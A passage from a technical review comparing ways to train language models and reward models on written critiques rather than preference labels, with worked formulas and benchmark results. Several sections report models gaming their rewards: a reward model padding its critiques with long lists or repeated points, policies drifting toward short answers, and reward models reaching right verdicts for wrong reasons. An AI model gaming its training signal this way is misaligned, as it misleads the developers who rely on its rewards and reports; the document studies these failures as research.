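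This comparison is more closely matched than most between critiques and labels, because it used equal numbers of pairs and nearly equal annotation time, and people judged the results. But it is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between ordinary pairs and the best method ran from 4 to 247 points. Scheurer and colleagues found that models improve their answers even without a critique, so some of the gain might have been possible without the annotators. CH-Wang and colleagues leave to future work whether the rewriting model could have inferred what was wrong with a passage, and whether a model could have supplied the highlights.

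Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa = 0.47) but rarely marked the same passages for the same reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this variation reflects omission more than disagreement, since annotators did not have to list every fault and might accept another annotator's complaint on seeing it. Asking annotators to endorse or reject each other's highlights would test this.

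### Asking for an answer that earns praise

A policy can also learn from critiques without any revised answers. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) place the critique before the request and train the model to reproduce the answer that received it. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. After enough examples, it has learned which answers tend to follow critiques such as "accurate and concise" or "cites a law that does not exist". When the policy is used, the developer places praise before the request, and the policy writes the kind of answer that usually receives it.

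In probabilities, the policy learns that

P(answer given request and feedback) ∝ P(answer given request) × P(feedback given request and answer).

Suppose a model writes accurate, concise letters 10% of the time. A critic praises 80% of these as "accurate and concise", but gives the same praise to 5% of the other letters. So 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64% of the praised letters are accurate and concise. A model that has learned this pattern perfectly would therefore write accurate, concise letters 64% of the time when asked for a letter that earns that praise.

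Bad answers are useful in this scheme because the policy learns from them what to associate with bad reviews. In one test on mathematics problems, the original model's accuracy was 63.8%, while the trained policy's was 68.5% when prompted with praise and 17.1% when prompted with harsh criticism.

A second stage corrects the policy's errors about which answers earn praise. The policy generates each answer with a favorable comment as the target, and a critic then comments on the answer. Training pairs the answer with the critic's comment instead of the target. If the target was "accurate and concise" but the critic wrote "concise, but invents a law", the policy learns to associate the answer with the second comment.

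#### Results against scalar rewards

Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the critic. It also gave each answer a numerical score, and they used these scores to train a comparison model with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples several answers to a request and reinforces each one according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. Both models therefore received feedback from the same critic, and neither used human critiques.

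After the first stage, the feedback-conditional policy averaged 28.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, better than the original model's 27.0% but worse than the 30.4% from fine-tuning only on correct answers. The second stage raised the average to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%. On general reasoning, the policy reached 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best scalar method.

These experiments show that a policy can learn from text about as well as from scores when there is a right answer. They use tasks chosen because scalar rewards already work well there, and they don't test the cases where text should have the greatest advantage, such as letters that people might reject for different reasons.

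The method also relied partly on scores. In the first stage, Luo and colleagues chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem and used the critic's scores to identify which comments counted as praise. A developer with only human critiques would need another way to identify praise, which is harder when a comment is lukewarm, such as "fine, I suppose".

They also tested how much feedback quality matters by asking GPT-5-nano to write like an ordinary user instead of a professional reviewer. In a smaller set-up, accuracy was 32.8% with user-style comments and 35.3% with reviewer-style ones. The policy was fairly robust to casual wording, but a model imitating a user may not reproduce the contradictions and misunderstandings in real users' comments.

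When the policy generated answers meant to earn praise for concision, it wrote shorter ones, the critic praised their brevity, and further training shortened them again. This made training unstable until Luo and colleagues removed comments about length. The critiques had passed on a bias towards short answers, much as Lambert warned that preference labels can pass on a bias towards long ones.

### Improving the first attempt

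A critic can comment on each of a model's attempts during training, but no critic is present when a user makes a request, so the first attempt needs to be good. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, with a critique in between, taught the model to use critiques better. Its second attempts improved, but its first attempts improved little.

They developed two methods to fix this. In one, self-distillation, the policy writes a first attempt, receives a critique and writes a second attempt. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce a successful second attempt directly from the original request. This resembles imitation learning from language feedback, but it also makes failed second attempts less likely.

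The other method, feedback prediction, trains the policy to predict what the critic will write about its attempts, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. This is most useful when success is rare. On one of Song and colleagues' puzzles, the original model succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts, so the reward was almost always zero, but every failed attempt still produced a critique to learn from. Their mathematical analysis supports this explanation, but only for the start of training and under simplified conditions.

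Predicting critiques seems to work better as an addition to other training than as the main task. When Luo and colleagues trained a model only to write critiques, using the same brief comments as their own method, its mathematics accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. In the summary experiment, a policy that learned to write a critique followed by a revision won 26.1% of comparisons with human summaries, ten percentage points less than a policy that learned only the revisions.

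#### Why the baseline comes from first attempts

Reinforcement learning usually compares each reward with a baseline. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces an answer:

advantage = reward of the revision − baseline.

GRPO usually uses the group's average reward as its baseline, and here the group would consist of revisions. Suppose the policy makes eight revisions, each with a 90% chance of success and a reward of 1 if it succeeds. All eight succeed about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and then the average reward is 1, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group. If better critiques raise each revision's chance of success to 99%, this happens in about 92% of groups. Better critiques would therefore leave the policy with less to learn from, even if its first attempts were still failing.

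Song and colleagues use the average reward of the first attempts instead. If two of the eight first attempts succeed, the baseline is 0.25, so each successful revision has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one −0.25. If all eight revisions succeed, they all keep the 0.75 advantage. The signal then disappears only when the first attempts all succeed too, and at that point the critiques are no longer necessary.

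The policy wrote the revisions after reading a critique, so it might have been very unlikely to write them without one. The usual correction is to weight each revision by the ratio of its probabilities with and without the critique. On competition mathematics, the logarithm of this ratio averaged about 142, which makes the weights far too extreme to use. Song and colleagues left out the correction, accepting some bias in exchange for stable training. In their tests, this worked better than limiting the size of the weights.

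#### Results by task

The table compares first attempts after each kind of training. The writing scores are out of 10, and the other figures are percentages of problems solved. In two-attempt training, the policy received a critique before its second attempt but learned only from the scalar rewards.

| Task | Scalar reward, one attempt | Scalar reward, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
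|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Distances in a grid | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench stories | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were very large on two of the three puzzles. On the third, the grid-distance puzzle, two-attempt training with scalar rewards had already reached 95%. The gains on mathematics were much smaller, and the differences on AIME mean little because it has only 30 questions. Song and colleagues suggest that feedback helps most when the test problems closely resemble the training problems, as they did for the puzzles and stories.

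The critic, Qwen3-235B, had about 30 times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter policy, and it sometimes gave away the solution. In one shortest-path puzzle, the policy had claimed that no route existed. The critique listed every square on the way to the destination, and the policy's next attempt followed that route. Part of the gain may therefore come from copying a stronger model's solutions, which the scalar methods without critiques could not do. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) also uses a stronger model as the critic, with Claude Opus 4.1 criticising stories by an 8-billion-parameter model.

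To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse, so the content helped, but this test doesn't show whether it helped by explaining the mistake or by giving away the answer. A developer could find out which by removing critiques that contain the solution and training again.

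The puzzle and mathematics results are accuracy scores, and models judged the writing. People critiquing a letter would seldom give away a complete solution, and they would disagree with each other more. Song and colleagues expect that real feedback may be noisy or subjective enough to need filtering, and filtering would bring back the risk of discarding minority views.

### Learning from users' replies

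Self-distillation can also use messages that real users wrote. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied it to about 14,000 conversations with chatbots. Their method doesn't need a second attempt. It calculates how likely the policy would be to write each token of the original answer with and without knowing the user's next message. The learning signal for a token is

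log [P(token, knowing the reply) / P(token, not knowing it)].

In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Given the complaint, the policy would still write "YES" but would be much less likely to continue. If the probability of the token after "YES" falls from 80% to 10%, that token's training signal is log(0.1/0.8) ≈ −2.1, and training makes it less likely in similar conversations. The complaint mainly affects the words it concerns, whereas a scalar reward would lower the probability of the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

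What the policy learns depends on how it interprets the user's reply. If a user writes "shorter" because the letter has to fit on a postcard, the policy may learn to write shorter letters for every user. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the training signal matches the user's preferences, but only under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the policy uses their replies.

Results varied between models. On AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of everyday requests, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% and the smaller Qwen3-4B from 37.9% to 46.1%. However, Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a benchmark of hard mathematics and coding requests. Two Olmo models gained less than two points on every benchmark. People wrote the feedback at no annotation cost. These figures compare each model only with itself before training, so they don't show whether the same number of preference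 labels would have worked better, or whether the users who complained would have liked the new answers.

### A critic and an editor trained on human critiques

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project used far more human critiques than any of these experiments. Wang and colleagues trained one 70-billion-parameter model, the critic, to write critiques like the annotators'. They trained another, the editor, on about 14,500 answers that people had revised in response to critiques. When the system receives a request, a third model writes an answer, the critic writes ten critiques of it, and the editor revises it using up to three of them. The human critiques improve answers without changing the model that first writes them.

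The editor at first returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critiques named clear faults. Human editors had usually kept most of the original text, so a model trained to imitate them could do well on average by copying. Wang and colleagues got the editor to act on the critiques by training it with a scalar reward model that had learned to score good edits above unchanged answers and edits that did not address the critiques.

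Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Arena Hard is an automatic benchmark of difficult requests, and AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of easier ones.

| System | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Trained critic and trained editor | 87.0 | 62.8 |
| Same, without reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Trained editor without critiques | 84.5 | 67.4 |
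| Trained critic, original model edits | 85.4 | 66.2 |
| Original model criticises and edits | 84.6 | 64.6 |

Comparing the third and fourth rows gives the clearest test of the critiques, because neither editor was trained with reinforcement learning and both learned from the same edits. Critiques raised the score by 1.9 points on difficult requests and lowered it by 3.0 on easier ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that hard requests need specific guidance and simple ones don't. That is plausible, but each Arena Hard score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the gain on difficult requests could be due to chance.

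The original model was a poor substitute for the trained critic on difficult requests. Its critiques were four to five times as long and often asked for more detail, which lengthened the average final answer from about 2,200 characters to 3,600. This suggests that imitating human critics taught the trained critic something about what to leave out.

#### Spending the same computation another way

A developer could use the extra computation to write more answers instead of criticising one. Wang and colleagues had the original model write 16 answers and a reward model pick the best, which scored 88.5 on Arena Hard. A system with eight answers and 16 useful critiques of each generated roughly as much text and scored 91.0. With a newer model choosing the final answer, it reached 92.7 as of 5 March 2025, slightly above DeepSeek R1 at 92.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4. Much stronger models have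 since replaced all of these, but the comparison with the best of 16 still matters because it shows, as the summary experiment did, that critiques and a reward model worked better together than the reward model did alone.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small human evaluation. Of 44 pairs of answers, people preferred the full system's answer in 16 and the original model's in seven, and rated the other 21 about the same. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time. The original model gave a single unrevised answer, not the best of 16 answers, so this test doesn't separate the benefit of the critiques from that of choosing among several answers.

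The researchers also trained models to produce the full system's answers directly, so that users would not have to wait for a critic and an editor. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard. The first drafts came from a stronger model that scored 85.0 unaided, so most of the gain probably came from imitating that model. When the stronger model was trained on its own revised answers, its score rose to 88.4. This 3.4-point gain is a better estimate of the system's contribution, but it includes the effect of the reward model that chose the answers. To isolate the effect of the critiques, a developer could train a second copy of the stronger model on the best of 16 unrevised answers and ask people to compare the two copies.

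## Experiments that train a reward model on critiques

Developers can also use critiques to improve the reward model, which they then use to train the policy as usual. People don't have to critique every answer this way, because a reward model trained on a few thousand critiques can score millions of other answers. Most of this work uses generative reward models, because they write critiques that developers can compare with human ones.

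Some reward models write a critique before giving a verdict. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning on preference labels alone, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The reward applies to the whole output, so a correct verdict reinforces every sentence of the critique, including any false ones.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A bad method seldom leads to the right answer on a mathematics problem with thousands of possible answers, but a comparison has only two possible verdicts. A model choosing at random between the landlord letters would still pick A half the time. If its critique praises A's professional layout, training reinforces that praise along with the verdict.

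Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models pick the better answer but write a flawed critique. They had several models judge pairs of answers from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each model's critique with the human one. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a reward model trained on labels. Models that picked the wrong answer almost never wrote a sound critique. On a standard set of mathematics problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

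In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the reasons in human explanations models could reproduce. They took 250 pairs of answers from each of HelpSteer3's four domains, used GPT-5 to split each human explanation into separate points, and kept the pairs with three to seven points. Each of 19 models gave a verdict and a fixed number of reasons, such as its top five. Another model matched these reasons with the human points, using each reason at most once so that one vague remark couldn't count several times. The best models recovered about 40% of the human points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's share of recovered points was almost 50% lower.

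In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The annotators and both models preferred answer B. The annotators noted that A never named the product, used hashtags and broke the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. o3 found three of these four points, and o3-mini found none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but did not check their length.

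Binghai Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that the model gives right verdicts for wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Nothing in the experiments suggests that o3-mini was trying to mislead anyone.

A score of 40% is also hard to interpret. A model that gives five reasons can match at most 71% of a list of seven, and people seldom give identical reasons either, as the experiment on highlighted passages showed. A natural baseline would be the share of one annotator's points that a second annotator also gives. Without it, the gap between o3 and o3-mini is more informative than the gap between 40% and 100%. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old, and current ones may do better.

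### How training on labels changes the reasons

Training on labels alone can improve a model's verdicts while making its reasons worse. In tests by Binghai Wang and colleagues, the share of human points that a model recovered fell after label-only training, from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on a separate set of creative-writing examples. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Labels reward a verdict equally whether it is based on careful checking or a superficial cue, so the training does nothing to preserve the checking.

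*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) found a similar decline in a 14-billion-parameter model. Training on labels alone raised the model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share barely changed in an 8-billion-parameter model.

The reasons behind a reward model's verdicts matter even when the verdicts are right, because during training the policy writes answers unlike those in any test set and learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. A reward model that scores letter A higher because of its layout will give the right verdict on the landlord letters, but it will also favour any other well-formatted letter, including one that cites an invented law.

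Lai and colleagues trained two copies of the same policy, one with RRM-32B as the reward model and the other with Qwen3-14B. The reward models' accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point, but on HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were based on the wrong reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Both policies earned steadily more reward during training. On outside tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

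Two reward models can differ in many ways, so Lai and colleagues also compared all the reward models they had used for training. On HelpSteer3, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the average score of the policy it trained. The correlation was 0.95 for the share of pairs on which both the reward model's verdict and its reasons were right. Both figures come from a handful of reward models, several of which the researchers had trained themselves. The models' accuracies all fell between about 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation with accuracy hard to find.

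### Rewarding the annotator's main points

The most direct remedy is to give the reward model extra credit when its critique resembles a human one. Zongqi Wang and colleagues call their version RM-NLHF. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracts the decisive points from the human critique and from the reward model's critique, and counts how many match. A match requires the same point about the same answer. The overlap is

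F1 = 2 × matches / (human points + model points).

A wrong verdict scores 0, whatever its critique contains. A right verdict scores 1, plus a bonus if the overlap is above 0.5.

If the human critique identifies a fatal error, that error counts as the only human point. Suppose the annotator's critique of the landlord letters treats B's invented law as fatal. A reward model that names only the invented law has an overlap of 1. If it adds one more decisive reason, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67, and it still gets the bonus. If it adds two, the overlap is exactly 0.5 and it gets no bonus, even if both extra reasons are true.

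The formula has to penalise points that aren't in the human critique. When the researchers first rewarded only the share of human points recovered, the reward model learned to write very long lists of criticisms, and its benchmark scores fell. Even with F1, which penalises additions, longer training eventually produced critiques that repeated the same point, so the researchers told GPT-5-mini to give those critiques no credit.

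Human critiques covered only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs. For the rest, a second model predicted the bonus from the request, the two answers and the reward model's critique. It kept learning throughout training because its predictions became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed. In a smaller test on HelpSteer3, using human critiques for half the pairs and predicted bonuses for the other half worked about as well as using human critiques for all of them. When the other half had only labels and no predicted bonus, the reward model did worse than one trained only on labels. Zongqi Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting reward signals.

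#### Results

The main comparison trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same data and settings, one with the critique reward and one without. The reported averages over seven benchmarks are 0.648 with the reward and 0.616 without it. But the seven individual scores listed for the model with the reward average 0.634, so the gain appears to be about 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.2. Scores improved on all seven benchmarks, so the effect is probably real but modest.

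The critiques themselves changed more. On HelpSteer3, the model trained with the critique reward used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the label-only model. Words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues then trained a policy with each reward model. On Arena Hard, the policy trained with the critique-based reward model won 52% of comparisons and the other policy won 39%; the rest were ties. The winning policy also wrote shorter answers, so length doesn't explain its lead. Four language models judged the answers, and the margin varied widely between them, from 58% to 34% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge to only 47% to 42% with Kimi K2.5. No people took part in this evaluation, so it doesn't show whether HelpSteer3's annotators would have endorsed the new answers.

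The critique-based reward model was also better at choosing among programs. The original policy solved 77% of problems on a coding benchmark. Using the critique-based reward model to pick the best of eight attempts raised this to 86%, while using the label-only reward model lowered it slightly, to 75%. On mathematics the two were much closer, at 67.6% and 66.0%.

### Scoring separate reasons in order

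Binghai Wang and colleagues reward each matched reason separately and give more credit when matches come early in the list. They use average precision, a measure from search engines:

AP = sum of the precision at each matching position / number of human reasons,

where the precision at a position is the share of the reasons up to that point that match.

Suppose an annotator gave three reasons and the reward model lists four, of which the first and third match the annotator's. Precision is 1 at the first position and 2/3 at the third, so average precision (AP) = (1 + 0.67) / 3 ≈ 0.56. If the same two matches came third and fourth, AP would be (1/3 + 2/4) / 3 ≈ 0.28. A reward model therefore scores higher if it first lists the reasons people are most likely to give.

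The measure doesn't account for which of the human reasons matters most. A reward model that puts A's excess length first and the invented law second gets the same score as one that puts them in the opposite order. The landlord critique, read without its label, also leaves unclear which reason matters most.

The final reward is AP if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right verdict with no matching reasons therefore gets 0, whereas it would still get 1 under RM-NLHF. The formula has to include the verdict because when the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

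With this reward, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% after label-only training. A 14-billion-parameter model gained three points on RM-Bench and nine on JudgeBench. Many questions in both benchmarks have checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and code, so these results show improvement in judging correctness more than in judging what people like.

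Training with the critique reward made the model's reasons much better on HelpSteer3, where it recovered 37.2% of the points that humans made, up from 25.1% before training. One-sided praise almost disappeared. On creative writing, which was not the source of the training critiques, the model recovered 25.3%, only 1.4 percentage points more than before training. There, the critique reward mainly prevented the decline that label-only training caused.

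Binghai Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train a policy. On creative-writing requests, the policy scored 69.1% with the critique-based model and 62.0% with the label-only one. On other hard requests, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a gap about as large as the margin of error on either score.

### Requiring both the verdict and the reasons

R-Align is the strictest of these methods. It gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and a judge model decides that the critique identifies the decisive factors in a reference explanation. Every other output gets 0, including a right verdict with the wrong reasons.

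Only some of the reference explanations drew on human comments. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged three annotators' comments into one explanation, with instructions to follow the majority and give less weight to nitpicking. The other datasets, which made up most of the training data, had labels but no comments, so Gemini wrote a justification to fit each label. R-Align's results are therefore better evidence that reasons matter than that human critiques are the best source of reasons.

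The 14-billion-parameter R-Align model reached 76.3% accuracy on HelpSteer3, slightly more than the 75.5% from label-only training. Of its correct verdicts, 29.2% had the wrong reasons, down from 46.9%. Lai and colleagues then used each model to train a policy that had averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks. Its average rose to 61.7 with the R-Align model and 59.4 with the label-only one. With the 8-billion-parameter versions, the average was 59.7 for R-Align and 57.6 for label-only, but the R-Align policy did worse on two of the eight benchmarks, including a test of following precise instructions.

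The measurements partly favour Gemini because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged whether each critique matched them. On HelpSteer3, only 5.6% of its own correct verdicts counted as having the wrong reasons, the lowest figure of any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.4% in this test, compared with 26% in the study by Zongqi Wang and colleagues, who used the same dataset. These rates depend heavily on who writes the reference explanations and who compares the critiques with them, so they are useful for ranking models within one study but misleading across studies.

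### Checklists learned from critiques

In the methods so far, a critique ends up as a reward and its content is then lost. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use critiques to learn checklists instead. Their training data consisted of 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs from other sources with labels only. The method works as follows:

1. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, converts the material from the human critiques into checklists of points that a good critique of each pair should cover.
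2. A second model, the checklist writer, learns to produce such a checklist from the request and the two answers, without seeing the critique or the label.
3. A third model, the checker, learns to mark each point on the checklist as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique.
4. The reward model trains on all 60,000 pairs. It earns 1 for a right verdict, plus up to 0.5 depending on how well its critique covers the checklist.

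For the landlord letters, a checklist might include "Response A exceeds the 100-word limit" and "Response B cites a law that does not exist". The checker marks the second point as missing if the reward model's critique never mentions the law, and as incorrect if the critique describes B's legal basis as sound.

The score for a critique is

2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m is the number of points matched, u the number missing and e the number incorrect. A critique with three points matched, one missing and one incorrect scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) ≈ 0.67. With a right verdict, its total reward is about 1.33. If the reward model had left out the incorrect point instead of getting it wrong, the score would have been 6/8 = 0.75. If it had got both points wrong, the score would have been 6/10 = 0.60. The formula therefore treats a misstatement as worse than an omission.

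Claims outside the checklist don't affect the score unless they conflict with a point on it. This is an advantage over F1 when the reward model gives a valid reason that the checklist lacks. But the reward model could also falsely claim that letter A has the wrong date without lowering its score.

#### When every verdict is wrong

Li and colleagues train with GRPO, which provides no training signal when all eight critiques in a group reach the wrong verdict, because every reward is 0. When this happens, they pick one critique at random and have the reward model revise it using the checklist and the checker's marks, but not the correct verdict. If the revision leads to the right verdict, it replaces the original critique. If its reward is 1.33 and the other seven rewards are 0, the group average is 0.17, so the revision has an advantage of about 1.17. Training then makes the revised critique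 more likely when the reward model sees only the request and the two answers.

#### Extending the checklists to pairs without critiques

The checklist writer continues to train alongside the reward model. On pairs with human critiques, it gets a higher reward when its checklist ranks the reward model's critiques in the same order as the human-derived checklist does. On the other 48,000 pairs, it gets a higher reward when its checklist scores critiques with correct verdicts above those with incorrect ones.

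The second kind of reward has the same weakness as inferring principles from labels, since a point can predict choices without being anyone's reason for them. The human critiques reduce this problem on a fifth of the data, but nobody checks the other checklists against what annotators thought. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check whether the checklist points were true of the answers, but that doesn't show whether people cared about them.

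#### Results and a second look at the earlier methods

Li and colleagues also retrained the two earlier methods on their own models and data, which is the closest thing to a replication. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, most of which use human preferences.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Labels only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
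| Average precision × verdict, 12,000 pairs | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| EnGRICH without the critique score | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| EnGRICH, checklist writer fixed early | 66.2% | 66.7% |

EnGRICH beat label-only training by about three points with both models, while the two earlier methods roughly matched label-only training. This may be partly because RM-NLHF originally had three times as many human critiques. Researchers also have more incentive to tune their own method than its rivals. The average-precision method could use only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, a fifth of the total, yet it matched or nearly matched label-only training. That would be impressive if training on only the labels of those 12,000 pairs did much worse, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

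In the version shown in the last row, the checklist writer learned from the critiques at the start and then stopped learning. This version did little better than label-only training with one model and slightly worse with the other. Human critiques alone were therefore not enough to produce useful checklists for other kinds of data. Most of EnGRICH's gain depended on continuing to adjust the checklists during training, using both labels and critiques.

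A separate test gives stronger evidence that the critiques helped. Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 labels and trained with 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques. Benchmark accuracy and the quality of the reward model's critiques both improved as the number rose. Since the labels stayed the same, the critiques must have added information. But under the earlier assumption that a critique takes as long as a label, annotators could have produced about 12,000 more labels in the time they spent on the largest set of critiques. A fair test of whether critiques are worth the annotators' time would include training on those extra labels instead.

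The critiques from EnGRICH still differed greatly from the annotators', and most points made in either were missing from the other. With the Gemma model, 17% of correct verdicts had unsound critiques, compared with 26% when training left out the critique score. On pairs that every compared version judged correctly, the overlap between the reward model's reasons and the human reasons rose from 15.0 to 19.4 out of 100.

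A policy trained with the EnGRICH reward model scored 87.1% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 83.7% for one trained with the label-only reward model and 84.8% before training. On creative writing, the EnGRICH policy scored 21.4%, compared with 19.2% for the label-only policy and 15.2% before training. The policy trained with RM-NLHF scored 84.1% on instruction following and 19.7% on creative writing, only slightly above the label-only policy. RM-NLHF's advantage was much larger in the original experiment, where it led 52% to 39%, so the size of its effect on policies remains uncertain.

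### Whether models can match critiques reliably

All four methods use a language model to decide whether two critiques make the same point. This is a form of coding, and errors in it directly affect the reward.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested their matching method on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini's labels matched theirs on 42, or 86%. With so few examples, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 73% to 93%. The researchers acknowledge that the errors make training less stable and the reward model less accurate.

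The same small test gives a clear reason for collecting human critiques. Without a human critique for comparison, GPT-5-mini agreed with the researchers on only 24 of the 49 critiques it judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 36 without a human critique and 45 with one. These models seem to be much better at recognising that a critique matches a person's than at judging unaided whether it is sound.

The evidence for the other methods has similar limits. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's matching decisions with human ones on 53 cases and found high agreement (F1 = 0.90). During training, however, they used a cheaper model, which they checked against Gemini's decisions rather than people's. Binghai Wang and colleagues found that two different matching models gave nearly identical scores to the reward models they evaluated. This shows that the scores are reliable, but both matchers could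 make the same errors. The researchers also read 93 of the lists GPT-5 had produced from human explanations and found them faithful, which supports the splitting step but not the matching.

Splitting can lose information too, because GPT-5 was instructed to keep concrete reasons and drop generic subjective statements. A comment such as "B just feels cold" could be dropped even if the coldness decided the annotator's choice. The reward model would then learn to give only the reasons that are easiest to identify in the text.

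### Valid reasons that annotators left out

Annotators leave out things that matter to them, so a human critique is an incomplete list of good reasons. Suppose an annotator preferred letter A to letter B and wrote only that B cites a law that doesn't exist. The reward model also scores A higher, but its critique is that B never states what the tenant wants the landlord to do. If that is true, it may be a good reason, and the annotator might readily agree.

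R-Align and the average-precision method would both give this output no reward. RM-NLHF would give it credit for the verdict but withhold the bonus. EnGRICH would give it credit if the checklist happened to include the missing request. Over many examples, these methods, especially the first two, could teach a reward model to imitate what annotators tend to mention instead of what they would endorse.

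Lai and colleagues recognise the problem but consider it mostly theoretical. The strongest models rarely fail the test, which suggests to them that good judges converge on the same reasons. But a model wrote most of the reference explanations, so strong models may be converging on what other strong models would write. Even on HelpSteer3, a model merged the annotators' comments and played down their minor complaints.

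Nearly all the human critiques in these studies come from HelpSteer3, whose agreement filter had already removed some of the disagreement. A reward model that learns to match these critiques therefore learns one group's reasons. Zongqi Wang and colleagues caution that the critiques may not transfer to populations with different preferences, such as those in other regions or cultures.

The main exception is the creative-writing set that Binghai Wang and colleagues collected from other annotators. Models ranked in much the same order on it as on HelpSteer3, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But the researchers had three people annotate each of 350 examples and kept only the 207 on which all three agreed. They therefore excluded two-fifths of the examples because of disagreement, even though creative writing is where people are most likely to disagree for good reasons.

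Developers could measure the problem by showing annotators the reward model's unmatched reasons and asking whether they accept them. If annotators accepted 60% of these reasons, the current rewards would be penalising many sound ones, whereas an acceptance rate of 5% would mean that unmatched reasons are usually bad. Accepting a reason is quicker than writing one, so checking a few hundred critiques would take little time. Annotators might agree too readily with a fluent reason, as some did in the choice blindness experiments, so developers should include some reasons they know to be false.

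### Scalar models at small sizes

A developer who mainly wants accurate verdicts may not need critiques. In tests by Zongqi Wang and colleagues, three scalar reward models with 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.657 and 0.687 on the seven benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter generative model trained on human critiques scored lower, with a reported average of 0.648 (0.634 when recalculated). But the 32-billion-parameter version of the generative model averaged 0.730, slightly more than the 0.718 of a scalar model with 70 billion parameters.

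These models had different starting points and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing critiques. The type of question also matters. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where many answers can be checked, the best of the same three scalar models averaged 66.3%. Qwen3-14B averaged 76.8% after label-only training and 82.9% with the critique reward. Writing out a judgment probably helps more when the model has to work through a calculation or a program than when it has to predict which story people will like.

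Generative models are also slower. A scalar model can score eight answers to a request separately, but a generative model that only compares pairs needs a tournament. The tournaments in these experiments eliminated an answer after its second defeat, so eight answers require at least 14 comparisons, each with its own written critique.

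## Scores and written feedback compared under optimisation

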